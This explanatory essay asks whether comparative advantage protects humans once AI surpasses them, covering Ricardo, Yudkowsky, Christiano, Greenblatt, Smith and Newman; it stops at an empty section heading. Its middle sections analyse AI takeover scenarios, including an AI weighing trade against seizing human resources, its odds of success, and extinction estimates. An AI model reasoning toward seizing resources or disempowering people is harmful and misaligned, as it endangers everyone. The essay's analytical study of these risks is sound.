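# When the cost of keeping a weaker party alive exceeds what it can offer a stronger one in trade

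## Comparative advantage and what it assumes about survival

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better than the other at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo set it out in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), and textbooks still use it to explain why rich countries trade with poor ones. More recently, people have used it to argue that humans will still have something to sell even if AI systems come to do every kind of work better. They reason that the AI systems or their owners will do best to concentrate on what they are relatively best at and buy the rest.

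The usual reply is that people have to eat, and the land and energy that keep them alive have other uses. Trade will sustain a person only while their work is worth more than those resources would be elsewhere. To judge this reply, it helps to know what Ricardo's principle does and does not establish. Here, the stronger party is the one that is more productive at every task. In the AI case, the stronger party is advanced AI (or its owners) and the weaker party is humans.

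### Hotdogs and buns

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the reassuring view, imagines two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. In Freedonia it takes 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. In Sylvania each of those jobs takes 10 hours. Freedonia is faster at both, so it is not obvious why it should trade with Sylvania.

The reason is that the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. A Freedonian needs 36 minutes to make a hotdog and 16 to make a bun, so each hotdog takes the time needed for 2.25 buns. A Sylvanian needs 60 minutes for a hotdog and 40 for a bun, so each hotdog takes the time needed for only 1.5 buns. Economists call what a party gives up to make something its opportunity cost, and a party has a comparative advantage in whatever it can produce at the lower opportunity cost.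 Sylvania therefore has the comparative advantage in hotdogs, even though it is slower at making both goods, and Freedonia has it in buns.

Now suppose each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Each country still ends up with 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

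| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours for 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Buns given up per hotdog | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Hours for 30 of each, alone | 26 | 50 |
| Hours for 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia spends 8 hours making buns to trade for hotdogs that would have taken it 9 hours to make, and Sylvania spends 15 hours making hotdogs to trade for buns that would have taken it 20. Both gain because they trade at 2 buns per hotdog. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Sylvania could have made 1.5 buns and Freedonia 2.25, so any other rate between those two figures would also leave both better off.

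Ricardo's example, in the chapter *On Foreign Trade*, follows the same pattern. A given amount of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, and a given amount of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at both, yet it gains by making wine and buying English cloth. Ricardo applied the idea to individuals too. If one man is better than another at making both shoes and hats, but his lead is larger in shoes, he should make only shoes and leave the hats to the other.

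### What the theorem proves

The exact modern version of comparative advantage is narrower than commonly thought. *The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff 2007) assumes two countries, two goods, and labour as the only input. Each unit of a good takes a fixed amount of labour, however much the country produces. Markets are competitive, and each country has a fixed supply of labour that can move between industries but not between countries.

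Under those conditions, trade leaves each country at least as well off as it would be on its own. A party's outside option is what it has if it refuses to trade, which in Ricardo's model is whatever it can produce for itself. The proof rests almost entirely on the fact that a country would turn down any deal worse than its outside option.

"At least as well off" is weaker than "better off", and the difference matters most for the stronger party. Deardorff describes two outcomes. In one, each country makes only the good in which it has the comparative advantage, and both gain. In the other, one country is too small to meet the whole demand for its good, so the larger country keeps making both. World prices then equal the larger country's own costs, and the smaller country gets the entire gain while the larger one neither gains nor loses. The hotdog example fits the second outcome, since Freedonia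 still makes 15 of its own hotdogs. A competitive market would raise the price to 2.25 buns per hotdog. Sylvania would then need 43 hours and 20 minutes, and Freedonia would need 26 hours, the same as without trade.

This benefits the weaker party to a degree, but it also means that a much larger partner may lose nothing when the trade stops. The trade alone would then give the stronger party no reason to care whether the weaker one survives.

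The theorem also does not imply that the weaker party's gain is large. If Freedonia bargained as one bloc and held the price to 1.51 buns per hotdog, Sylvania would save about eight minutes out of its fifty hours, and the theorem would still hold.

The gain from trade can also shrink when the stronger party improves. Suppose Freedonians learn to make ten hotdogs in 4 hours instead of 6. They now give up 1.5 buns for each hotdog, the same as in Sylvania, so neither side gains from trade. Sylvania goes back to working 50 hours, as it would alone, which is five more than it worked while trading. Samuelson (2004) made this point in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, arguing that Chinese progress in goods where America used to have the advantage can permanently lower American real income per head.

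Progress in the other good has the opposite effect. If Freedonians halve the time they need to make buns, they give up 4.5 buns for each hotdog they make themselves, so they can offer Sylvania far more buns for one. Marginal Revolution University's *Comparative Advantage* gives the same kind of example, with a woman who gets better at fishing and so becomes willing to trade more fish for each of her neighbour's bananas. Some evidence suggests that Samuelson's case is not the normal one. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) simulated both kinds of growth in a model with many countries and found that most countries gained more when China caught up fastest in the industries where it had been relatively weak. The paper attributes this to world trade having many parties. It is less clear how much the result should reassure a party that faces only one kind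 of partner, which is improving at everything.

### What it takes for granted

The comparison with the outside option only makes sense if there is an outside option. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay prompted by Yudkowsky's, brings this out with an evil double of Ricardo in a mirror universe. There the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders its people to make wine or cloth. He still does best to divide the work by comparative advantage, since that gets the most out of both countries. Whether the Portuguese are any better off depends on what the dictator wants, because their alternative to working for him is death. Another essay, *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, puts the general point by calling comparative advantage a principle of optimization. It tells a planner who should do which job. That the worker benefits is a separate result, and it needs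 a worker who can say no. (Horses never could, which is why the first essay denies that the theorem covers them at all.)

The theorem also takes land for granted. Labour is the only input in Deardorff's version, so nobody in Freedonia could have any use for Sylvania's fields. Ricardo remarked that if English capital and labour could move freely, England's capitalists and the consumers of both countries would be better off if the wine and the cloth were both made in Portugal. English cloth keeps its market because capital and labour mostly stay at home. Ricardo's explanation was that owners fear for capital they cannot watch over and people dislike leaving the country of their birth. He said he would be sorry to see these feelings weaken, but an AI system that can run in any data centre need not share them.

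The last assumption matters most here. Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic works only if everyone's labour continues to exist, which fairly describes the textbook model. Deardorff treats the supply of labour as fixed, and the Saylor Academy textbook lists full employment among the assumptions. In this model, Sylvania has its hours of labour to sell however little they pay.

In a ten-hour day, a Sylvanian can make six hotdogs with buns without trade, or end up with six and two-thirds by trading at Yudkowsky's price. If survival takes five a day, the Sylvanian can live without trade and lives a little better with it. If it takes seven, the Sylvanian starves either way. The theorem is true in both cases because it only compares trading with not trading, regardless of whether either provides enough to survive.

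Ricardo's wine and cloth example leaves out whether labourers earn enough to survive, though he had addressed this two chapters before the one on trade. There he defined the "natural price" of labour as the price that lets labourers live and raise enough children to keep up their numbers. When pay falls below it, he wrote, privation reduces the number of labourers until wages recover.

### Wages, upkeep and rent

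Suppose three hired hands on a farm bring in £30 of produce a week, and a fourth raises this to £36. The extra output from one more unit of an input is its marginal product, so the fourth hand's marginal product is £6. Where farmers compete for hands, the wage settles close to the marginal product, because a farmer who pays £5 for work worth £6 will lose the worker to a neighbour who offers £5.50.

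The subsistence cost is the price of the food, shelter, space and energy one person needs to stay alive. If the hand can live on £4 a week, his wage covers this cost with £2 to spare.

The resource opportunity cost is what the land, energy and matter that sustain him would yield in their best other use. Suppose the land that grows his food and holds his cottage would bring in £9 a week if planted with flax. Keeping him there then costs £9 a week in lost flax income, even though he pays only £4. A long lease, or a landlord who hasn't heard about flax, can keep his payment below £9 for a while. Once flax growers are free to bid for this land and all the other land like it, the price of his food and lodging will rise towards £9, and his £6 will no longer cover it, even though he works as well as before.

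More land would solve the problem, but land is a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot increase. The farmers can drain and manure the valley floor, but they cannot enlarge it. A scarce resource of this kind earns its owner rent, which is income from owning something rather than from working. Whoever owns the plot under the cottage can collect up to £9 a week from a flax grower. If the hand owns it, he can live on the rent, but only as long as others respect his title.

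Once land is included, a country can gain without its workers gaining. Deardorff notes that in the simple model the real wage, meaning what a wage will buy, rises whenever the country does better, because all income goes to labour. Ricardo's wider theory does not guarantee this. His preface divides the produce of the earth among landowners, owners of capital and labourers, and one group can gain while another loses. In one of his examples, a labourer earns £24 a year when corn costs £4 a quarter (an old measure of grain), enough to buy six quarters. As population grows and farmers turn to worse land, corn rises to £5. The labourer's pay rises to £25, which buys five quarters. Rent rises by more than the price of corn, so the landlord gains in both money and corn.

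Ricardo described a case in which workers' food has a more profitable use. In a late chapter on machinery, he imagined employing a hundred men on his farm and finding that the food of fifty of them would earn him more if he fed it to horses, even after interest on the price of the horses. He said that he would make the switch and that it would not be in the men's interest. Some might find work in manufactures or as servants if the farm's income grew enough to pay for them as well as the horses. Otherwise the population would become "redundant", his word for people whom the available funds could not employ.

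Those fifty men could still do everything they could do the day before, but they had no fields of their own to go back to, and their food was worth more in another use. Sylvania is safe from this in the hotdog example only because nobody in Freedonia can bid for Sylvanians' food or the land it grows on. If the stronger party can bid up the price of the weaker party's upkeep, the weaker party's work may no longer pay for it.

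## The argument that trade ends when upkeep costs more than the work returns

### Horses, hay and sunlight

Yudkowsky used the hotdog arithmetic as a step in a 2024 argument against people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He also addressed the hope that humans could trade for what they need.

He answers that hope with the example of horses. A horse pulls as well after engines arrive as it did before, but engines make hauling cheap. Once a day's hauling earns less than a day's hay costs, the owner does better without the horse. The owner can use comparative advantage to choose the horse's best job, but even that job may not earn enough to buy the hay.

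The same reasoning applies to sunlight. Suppose a superintelligence builds a Dyson shell, which surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and catches all its light. Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up that share of the light. Yudkowsky compares this to the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77.

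Yudkowsky compares people buying sunlight from a superintelligence to selling Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might value the Oreo at more than $77, but he won't pay that much while shops sell them for less. Similarly, a superintelligence could let the light through and take whatever people made with it, or keep the light and make things itself. Trade protects Earth only if the people's goods are worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they were.

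The sunlight argument requires the stronger party to get more of what it wants from each unit of the scarce resource, in this case light. Freedonians produce more per hour than Sylvanians at every task, but they are less than twice as fast at making hotdogs. If Freedonians ate twice as much as Sylvanians, the Sylvanians would make more hotdogs per meal, and anyone with a limited stock of food would do better to feed them. A superintelligence that can redesign its own hardware seems likely to meet this requirement, but being cleverer or faster isn't enough by itself.

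The argument also assumes that the stronger party has a use for all the available light. A superintelligence content with a few gigawatts would never build the shell. Yudkowsky replies that companies would keep building AIs after making a contented one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call that a failure and build another. He also expects training to produce systems with many goals, at least one of which would always benefit from a little more energy. And a lazy AI might find it easiest to build an energetic one to do its work. These are claims about which AI systems people will end up with, and someone who rejects them can still accept what he says about trade.

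Before 2024, commenters on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, had already noticed that Ricardo's principle compares trading with a less capable party to ignoring it. If the stronger party can also break the weaker one up and build something better from the parts, trade has to beat that option too. Nate Soares (2023) applied this to cows in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that one big reason humans haven't taken cows apart is that nobody yet knows how to rearrange the same matter into something more useful. He thinks the number of cows might collapse if laboratory meat succeeds. On this view, the resource opportunity cost of a cow, or a person, rises as others learn new uses for the matter it is made of.

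### Three tests

These arguments all compare what a weaker party provides with what it uses up, but they differ in who holds the resources. In Yudkowsky's example, the horses' owner also controls the hay. The Native Americans he also mentions held land that Europeans wanted. A wage earner without property has to buy his upkeep from whoever will sell it.

Take the owner of the horse first. Write *MP* for the marginal product of the worker, human or animal, and *R* for the resource opportunity cost. An owner who cares only about output keeps the worker if

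*MP* ≥ *R*

The floor is the point at which the value of the work equals the cost of the worker's upkeep. Below it, the work no longer covers the cost of the resources that sustain the worker.

For someone who buys his own upkeep, what counts is the wage, *w*, and the subsistence cost, *S*. With no other income, he survives if

*w* ≥ *S*

The words "with no other income" matter because someone with rental income or a pension can live well without a wage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a forecast of very low human wages, but warned that wages and welfare are different things.

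If the weaker party owns the resources, a stronger party may be able to take them. Write *G* for what the stronger party gains from trade, *V* for what the resources are worth to it, and *C* for what it would cost to take them, including damage, retaliation and the risk of failure. It prefers trade if

*G* ≥ *V* − *C*

The farm hand on the flax land can go through all three. His work is worth £6 a week, he can live on £4, and his plot would bring in £9 if it were planted with flax. If the farmer pays him £5, the farmer gains £1 a week by hiring him.

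If the farmer owns the plot, he compares the hand's £6 with the £9 from flax and clears the cottage. If the hand rents the plot on an old lease from someone else, he lives on his £5 with £1 to spare. If the hand owns it, courts and angry neighbours might make holding on to the stolen plot cost the farmer £10 a week, more than the flax would bring in, so he keeps hiring the hand. If the courts stopped working and that cost fell to £2, taking the plot would bring him £7 a week, compared with the £1 he makes from hiring.

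The table changes the figures a few at a time. The plot is worth £9 a week throughout.

| | Would an owner keep him? | Can he live on his wage? | Would a stronger neighbour rather trade than take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work worth £6, wage £5, living costs £4, taking costs £10 | No (6 < 9) | Yes (5 ≥ 4) | Yes (1 ≥ −1) |
| Flax growers push living costs up to £9 | No (6 < 9) | No (5 < 9) | Yes (1 ≥ −1) |
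| Living costs stay at £4, but taking costs only £2 | No (6 < 9) | Yes (5 ≥ 4) | No (1 < 7) |
| Work worth £12, wage £10, living costs £9, taking costs £2 | Yes (12 ≥ 9) | Yes (10 ≥ 9) | No (2 < 7) |

In the second row, nobody robs the hand or breaks a contract with him, but he still can't live on his wage. In the last row, he has doubled his output and can cover his upkeep even at flax prices, but he is still worth robbing. An employer must pay for his work and keeps only the £2 difference between £12 and £10, while a thief keeps the whole value of the land, less the trouble of taking it. Higher productivity protects the weaker party from theft only to the extent that the stronger party shares in the gain.

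A thief who could also force the hand to work would calculate differently. The hand, working from his old cottage, would bring in £12, while flax would bring in only £9, so the thief would keep him there, alive and unpaid. The owner's test applies again once the thief has taken the land.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an essay from the same forum discussions, compares trade with theft using joules, a unit of energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, he gets them for half the energy he would have used to make them, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, as Ricardo would expect. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person spent on one, so it would gain 10,000 joules by taking that energy,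 compared with the 10 it saves by trading.

The essay estimates how small a chance of success the AI would accept. Against someone who makes a hundred videos a day, in a world that lasts one day, it would try even at one chance in fifty thousand. That figure is too low if a failed attempt ends the trade. The AI would then be risking 1,000 joules of gains from trade for a million joules of resources, so it would need a chance better than one in a thousand, and a higher one if anyone punished the attempt. Those odds are still alarming. The essay adds that a longer future makes the AI willing to try at worse odds. This is true if the attempt brings a one-off loss, such as from a battle, but not if the AI would lose only the trade, because that loss grows along with the gains.

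The same essay explains why countries seldom treat each other like this. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, and an invader would need time to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. Wars also do damage, and the invader's own public may refuse to support one. In the formula, *V* is low and *C* is high. An invader that wanted only the land or the sunlight would have less reason to hold back, since it would not need the people or their factories.

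For now, an AI would lose a great deal by taking everything. AI Impacts, another research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself as well. People run the power stations and the chip factories. But as machines learn to do those jobs, both *C* and the value of human work fall, so the same progress can weaken two of the weaker party's protections at once.

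### A minimum wage set by biology

The owner's test is simple if energy is the only cost. A human body uses about 100 watts, and Grant Slatton argued on X that this acts as a minimum wage imposed by biology. The idea spread through a LessWrong debate over whether AI would do to people what engines did to horses.

Suppose a machine can do the same work as a person on 10 watts, and anyone can build more of these machines. Competition among machine owners pushes the price of an hour's work down to the price of the 10 watt-hours the machine uses, and nobody will pay a person more for the same work. A person uses 100 watt-hours in an hour, so an hour's wage buys at most a tenth of the energy the person needs for that hour. Someone who works eight hours a day but needs energy for all twenty-four can buy at most a thirtieth of it. Even working around the clock, a person would have to do ten times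 as much work as the machine to break even.

Workers can specialize where they have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live. One participant in the debate imagined AI systems that are only twice as good as the best economists but a thousand times as good as the best programmers. If those systems run on 10 watts, an economist's hour replaces half an hour of machine time, which uses 5 watt-hours, while a programmer's hour replaces only 0.01 watt-hours. People's comparative advantage would be in economics, where they would earn 500 times as much as in programming but still only a twentieth of what they need to live.

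The argument depends heavily on the assumption that anyone can build more machines. If chips are scarce, an hour of machine work, or of equivalent human work, sells for more than the cost of the energy the machine uses. The argument's defenders reply that machines are easier to add than people. One of them estimated that a new human worker takes about twenty years and $300,000, while another AI worker takes about twenty minutes to start. But the twenty minutes applies to starting another copy of the software, which still needs a chip to run on.

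The economist Ben Golub objected that Slatton's "minimum wage" was actually a cost. Golub allowed that Slatton might be right on the merits but thought he used economic ideas carelessly. A defender on LessWrong answered that a person with no other wealth will refuse a wage worth less than 100 watts, because they would starve on it. No law sets that limit, but it should have the same effect as a legal minimum wage.

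Golub has the stronger argument, and not only about the word. A legal minimum wage forbids bargains that both sides would accept, while biological needs do not. A person with a pension could happily work for the price of 20 watts. A starving person may also accept half a ration, since it is better than none, and starve more slowly. The number of workers then falls because people die or have fewer children, as Ricardo described, rather than because they turn down jobs.

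Calling upkeep a cost makes Slatton's conclusion more worrying, because a government can repeal a minimum wage that prices people out of work but can't remove their need to eat. The cost may be reducible, and some participants in these discussions have imagined cheaper synthetic food, smaller bodies, or people living as software. One of them worried that poverty would then push everybody into such changes, whether or not they liked them.

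### Whether anyone would bear a tiny cost

Many people first respond to the sunlight argument by saying that Earth's share of the Sun's light, 4.5 parts in ten billion, is so small that a superintelligence with even a trace of goodwill would surely let Earth have it.

Earth's small share of the sunlight helps humans only if the superintelligence has some goodwill toward them. If humans have to earn that light through trade, what they can make with it is also tiny. The superintelligence still compares the human goods with what it could make from the same light, and the result is the same whether Earth takes a billionth of the Sun's output or a tenth.

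Yudkowsky makes a related reply to the appeal to size. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, but so could many people with far less money, so what matters is whether he wants to. Keeping eight billion human bodies running at 100 watts each would take 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. An AI that wanted people alive could therefore keep them alive in a much smaller solar system, while one that didn't would have no reason to give up any income for them. Random generosity wouldn't help much either, because Arnault would run out of money before he had bought three billion different things at $77 each, and there are many more possible things than that.

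Some readers on LessWrong found the comparison unfair to Arnault. One put his gifts to charity at around $100 million, over a million times the $77 at issue. Giving $77 to everyone would cost him more than $600 billion, but an AI would have only one Earth to spare. Another reader compared humanity to the founder of a small firm that Arnault had taken over and made enormously profitable. If the founder asked to keep the $77 a year he used to live on, Arnault might well agree. These points make a gift seem more natural for a human billionaire, but they leave open whether an AI would share the sympathy that motivates it.

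Goodwill fits easily into the test for theft. If *K* is the most the stronger party would give up to keep the weaker one alive and in possession of its resources, it leaves them alone when

*G* + *K* ≥ *V* − *C*

Yudkowsky's case depends on *K* being zero or very close to it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly by letting it expand sooner, since keeping Earth liveable might delay it by about a month. He argued that even a very faint preference about humans would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on respecting gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. He knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that would justify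 confidence that an AI would not care at all.

Soares answered that his post was about an AI completely indifferent to people, and that such an AI would kill them. It could take Earth as well as the rest of the solar system, as long as the energy in Earth's living things exceeded the energy needed to collect it. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expected it to build an improved imitation rather than leave existing people in peace, much as humans who set out to preserve nature might also redesign it to suit their tastes.

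The most detailed published version of Christiano's side is Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, most likely as a by-product of industrial growth. But he estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems would eventually reach, and that they are about 85% likely to have some motive to do so. They might care slightly about people, or others, such as aliens they meet later, might reward them for keeping people alive. Such a reward would be a form of trade in which humans were the goods. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail to save people, so the chance that a motive exists and is enough is roughly 70%.

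Christiano calls his comments low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so his numbers matter less than his reasons why slight goodwill might fail. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seems a serious loss. It might never get round to a task as minor as sparing humans, just as people and organisations often neglect minor tasks. Or several AI systems might be racing each other. The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is the share of the Sun's light that a single owner of the whole Sun would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. One competitor among many could lose a large share of everything to a rival by delaying a few days. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI might win too quickly.

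An AI that cares slightly about humans also might not spend a slight fraction of its resources on them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of his money on apples. If they cost the same and he doesn't care about variety, he buys only peaches. A billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, and an AI with a mild liking for Earth might like the galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that he meant caring enough to give up the billionth even when it is large in absolute terms. He argued that humans often care this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. So even if the fraction is tiny, the two sides still need to settle what kind of caring an AI would have, as well as how much.

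If Greenblatt is right, humans may survive even if they can't produce enough to cover their upkeep, but they would live on terms set by others. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts roughly this outcome. It argues that if AI systems value human welfare even slightly, people will probably live comfortably on modest resources but permanently lose control of the future.

An AI's slight goodwill would also do little to protect people during a struggle for power, when killing them might help it win. Greenblatt allows for this and for the chance that an AI might actively want people dead. He guesses that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. John Clark Levin thinks a middling outcome is less likely than that average suggests. He thinks people would probably fight back rather than let industry kill them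 by accident, and he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

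## The argument that scarce computing power keeps human work well paid

### An AI with better things to do

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, is more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he grants that AI may one day be better than people at every task. He still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that most people would have well-paid jobs, many of them much like those of 2024.

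Smith starts with a venture capitalist called Marc, who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because an hour he spends on letters is an hour he can't spend on deals. There is only one Marc, and Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit that applies to one producer but not the other. For AI, he thinks the constraint is compute, the computing power needed to run AI systems. The world has a finite amount of it at any moment, and human brains and muscles use none.

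Suppose a given amount of compute can provide either an hour with an AI doctor, worth $1,000, or electrical engineering worth $2,000. An hour with a human doctor is worth $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it for medicine means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The human doctor gives up far less. Smith doesn't say what else the doctor could do, but suppose her next best job would bring in $50. If the AI works as the doctor and the human takes that other job, they produce $1,050. If the AI does the engineering and the human works as the doctor, they produce $2,200.

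Smith expects economic growth to help keep human work well paid. If output per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. A doctor with two thousand such appointments a year would take in $4 million, which is a very high income today but less than half the average output per person in that society.

In the owner's test, Smith's argument depends on *R*, the resource opportunity cost, being low. If machines are short only of compute, the food and land that sustain a doctor have no better use. But Smith recognized that machines and people both need energy. If AI owners could turn more energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He mentioned two partial precedents: farm businesses that take most of the Colorado River's water, and the cash crops that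 historians think worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

Smith doubted it would come to that. He thought governments would probably limit AI's energy use or tax its owners, though they might not need to. According to Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little while factory costs have risen, so Smith reasoned that bottlenecks specific to chipmaking must be driving the increase.

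### Newman's objections

Steve Newman (2024), in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, answered with practical objections. People may do a job worse as well as more slowly, and few patients would choose a human surgeon with a lower success rate. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than an AI would need to do it. The jobs left to people may also change faster than people can retrain. Smith shares that last worry, and imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years and then leaving it to people again after medical schools have declined.

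The objection about quality weakens the doctor example more than it first seems to. The $200 could mean that the human doctor treats a fifth as many patients as the AI, equally well. Five of her hours then replace one of the AI's, so if an AI hour costs $500, she can charge $100 an hour. But the $200 could also mean that she gives a single patient care worth a fifth as much. A patient who needs one appointment gains $500 by buying $1,000 of care from the AI for $500. The human doctor can't match that even by working for free, because her care is worth only $200. In that case, she loses her last paying patient once the AI's price falls to $800.

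If the compute costs $2,000, she is safe on either reading. One of Newman's readers defended Smith on these grounds, arguing that AI would be in such demand for fusion research and curing diseases that nobody could afford to use it for lesser jobs.

Newman doubted that compute would stay so expensive. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, he imagined a planetary overlord who cares only about material wealth. He asked why the overlord would feed, clothe and house inefficient workers when the same resources could go into chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. He agreed that compute is always limited in the short run, but thought that over a longer period the biggest opportunity cost would come from failing to build more.

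Smith compared this to the classroom example in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. He said he didn't know whether people would find ways to turn energy into compute at any scale, since that depends on technology. Newman responded to the point about Rock's Law that companies would presumably keep building factories even at higher prices, and could build the previous kind if the newest became too expensive. Smith answered only "Yep," which concedes a good deal. Rock's Law is about the price of a factory, and a factory that costs twice as much can still make computing cheaper if it produces more than twice as much computing power.

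Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on most points. People will have plenty of work if some natural limit stops resources from flowing into ever more AI, and a law limiting the energy that goes to data centres would have the same effect. Otherwise, governments could share out wealth. Smith suggested nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to the public through something like the Alaska Permanent Fund. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, although Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind. Newman doesn't expect a natural limit. In his first reply, he had complained that once Smith relies on governments to keep people fed, Smith's argument belongs to politics rather than economics.

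### When anyone can build more

Several of Smith's readers objected that AI, unlike Marc, can be in two places at once. One of them imagined an AI that costs a cent an hour to run and earns $1,000 an hour trading stocks. Its owners would keep starting new copies, and each new copy would earn less than the last. Once another trader would earn less than the $100 an hour that an AI doctor could earn, they would start AI doctors instead. They would stop only when another doctor would earn just a cent an hour, so people would have to charge less than that to compete.

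If suppliers can expand compute at a constant cost, the opportunity cost of using it falls to the cost of supplying more. The engineering firm that would pay $2,000 gets its own compute, and the clinic no longer has to outbid it. If another AI doctor-hour costs $5 to provide, clinics can buy as many as they like for about $5 each. A human doctor who treats patients equally well but a fifth as fast can then charge at most $1 an hour.

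| Price of an AI doctor-hour | Most a human can charge per hour if she is slower | Most she can charge per hour if her care is worse |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $180 | $100 |
| $500 | $100 | Nothing |
| $5 | $1 | Nothing |

Smith answers this objection by saying that comparative advantage still matters however abundant AI becomes, as long as somebody has to choose where to use it. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI for minor tasks rises "without limit".

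But having to choose between uses of something doesn't by itself make it expensive. The world has a finite amount of flour at any moment, and some of it goes into wedding cakes that sell for hundreds of pounds, but bread is still cheap because millers can grind more flour. Growing demand keeps the price up only if suppliers can't meet it at the same cost. Smith's conclusion follows if the supply of compute is fixed or becomes steadily more expensive to expand, and his critics' conclusion follows if the supply can grow without steadily rising costs.

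The essay *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* explains that economists' instincts conflict here because an AI worker is both a worker and a manufactured product. Labour keeps its value when the number of workers grows, because people find new things for them to do. But when demand for a manufactured product grows, producers learn to make more of it, so the price doesn't stay high.

So far, AI has behaved more like the product. A 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, notes that the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. The essay argues that this can't continue, because transistor gates are now about 48 nanometres apart and can't be smaller than a carbon atom, which it puts at 0.34 nanometres. It concludes that density can improve only about 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and if transistors shrank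 that much in both length and width, about 20,000 times as many would fit on a flat chip.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give better evidence of a slowdown. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Yet they also report that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while better hardware contributed a factor of 45. Costs may stop falling one day, but Smith's argument requires them to stay high or rise.

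The cause of the compute shortage also matters. A shortage of chip factories raises the price of AI work without raising the price of bread, which suits Smith's argument. A shortage of electricity could raise both. Suppose the whole $5 cost of an AI doctor-hour is electricity. If electricity becomes ten times more expensive, the slower human doctor can charge $10 instead of $1, but she is no better off if her food and heating also cost ten times as much.

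Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, works out when each side would be right by comparing the supply of compute with the supply of problems worth giving it. While there are more problems than compute can handle, compute has a price and people earn money by saving it. If there is more compute than the problems require and AI can work without human help, some compute goes unused, its price falls to zero, and everyone who knows less than the AI is out of work. If compute is just as abundant but part of each job still needs a person, all the income goes to people. Garicano's example is radiology, where AI models had beaten doctors on some benchmarks by 2017 but demand for radiologists and their pay were at record levels in 2025.

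Garicano thinks entrepreneurs can keep compute scarce by finding more for it to do. To turn a messy need into a task an AI can attempt, they have to specify the job, supply the data and check the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and the AI solves 80% of those it tries, so each attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing a task costs $30, entrepreneurs keep adding tasks until they run out of compute, and its price settles at $50 per task. If preparing a task costs $90, nobody adds any, so compute sits idle and its price is zero.

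This calculation holds the amount of compute fixed. If data-centre owners are also adding compute, its price depends on who is adding faster, and Garicano himself describes the future of work as a race between the two. The result also guarantees only that people's wages are above zero, which could mean $1 an hour.

### Tabarrok on imperfect substitutes

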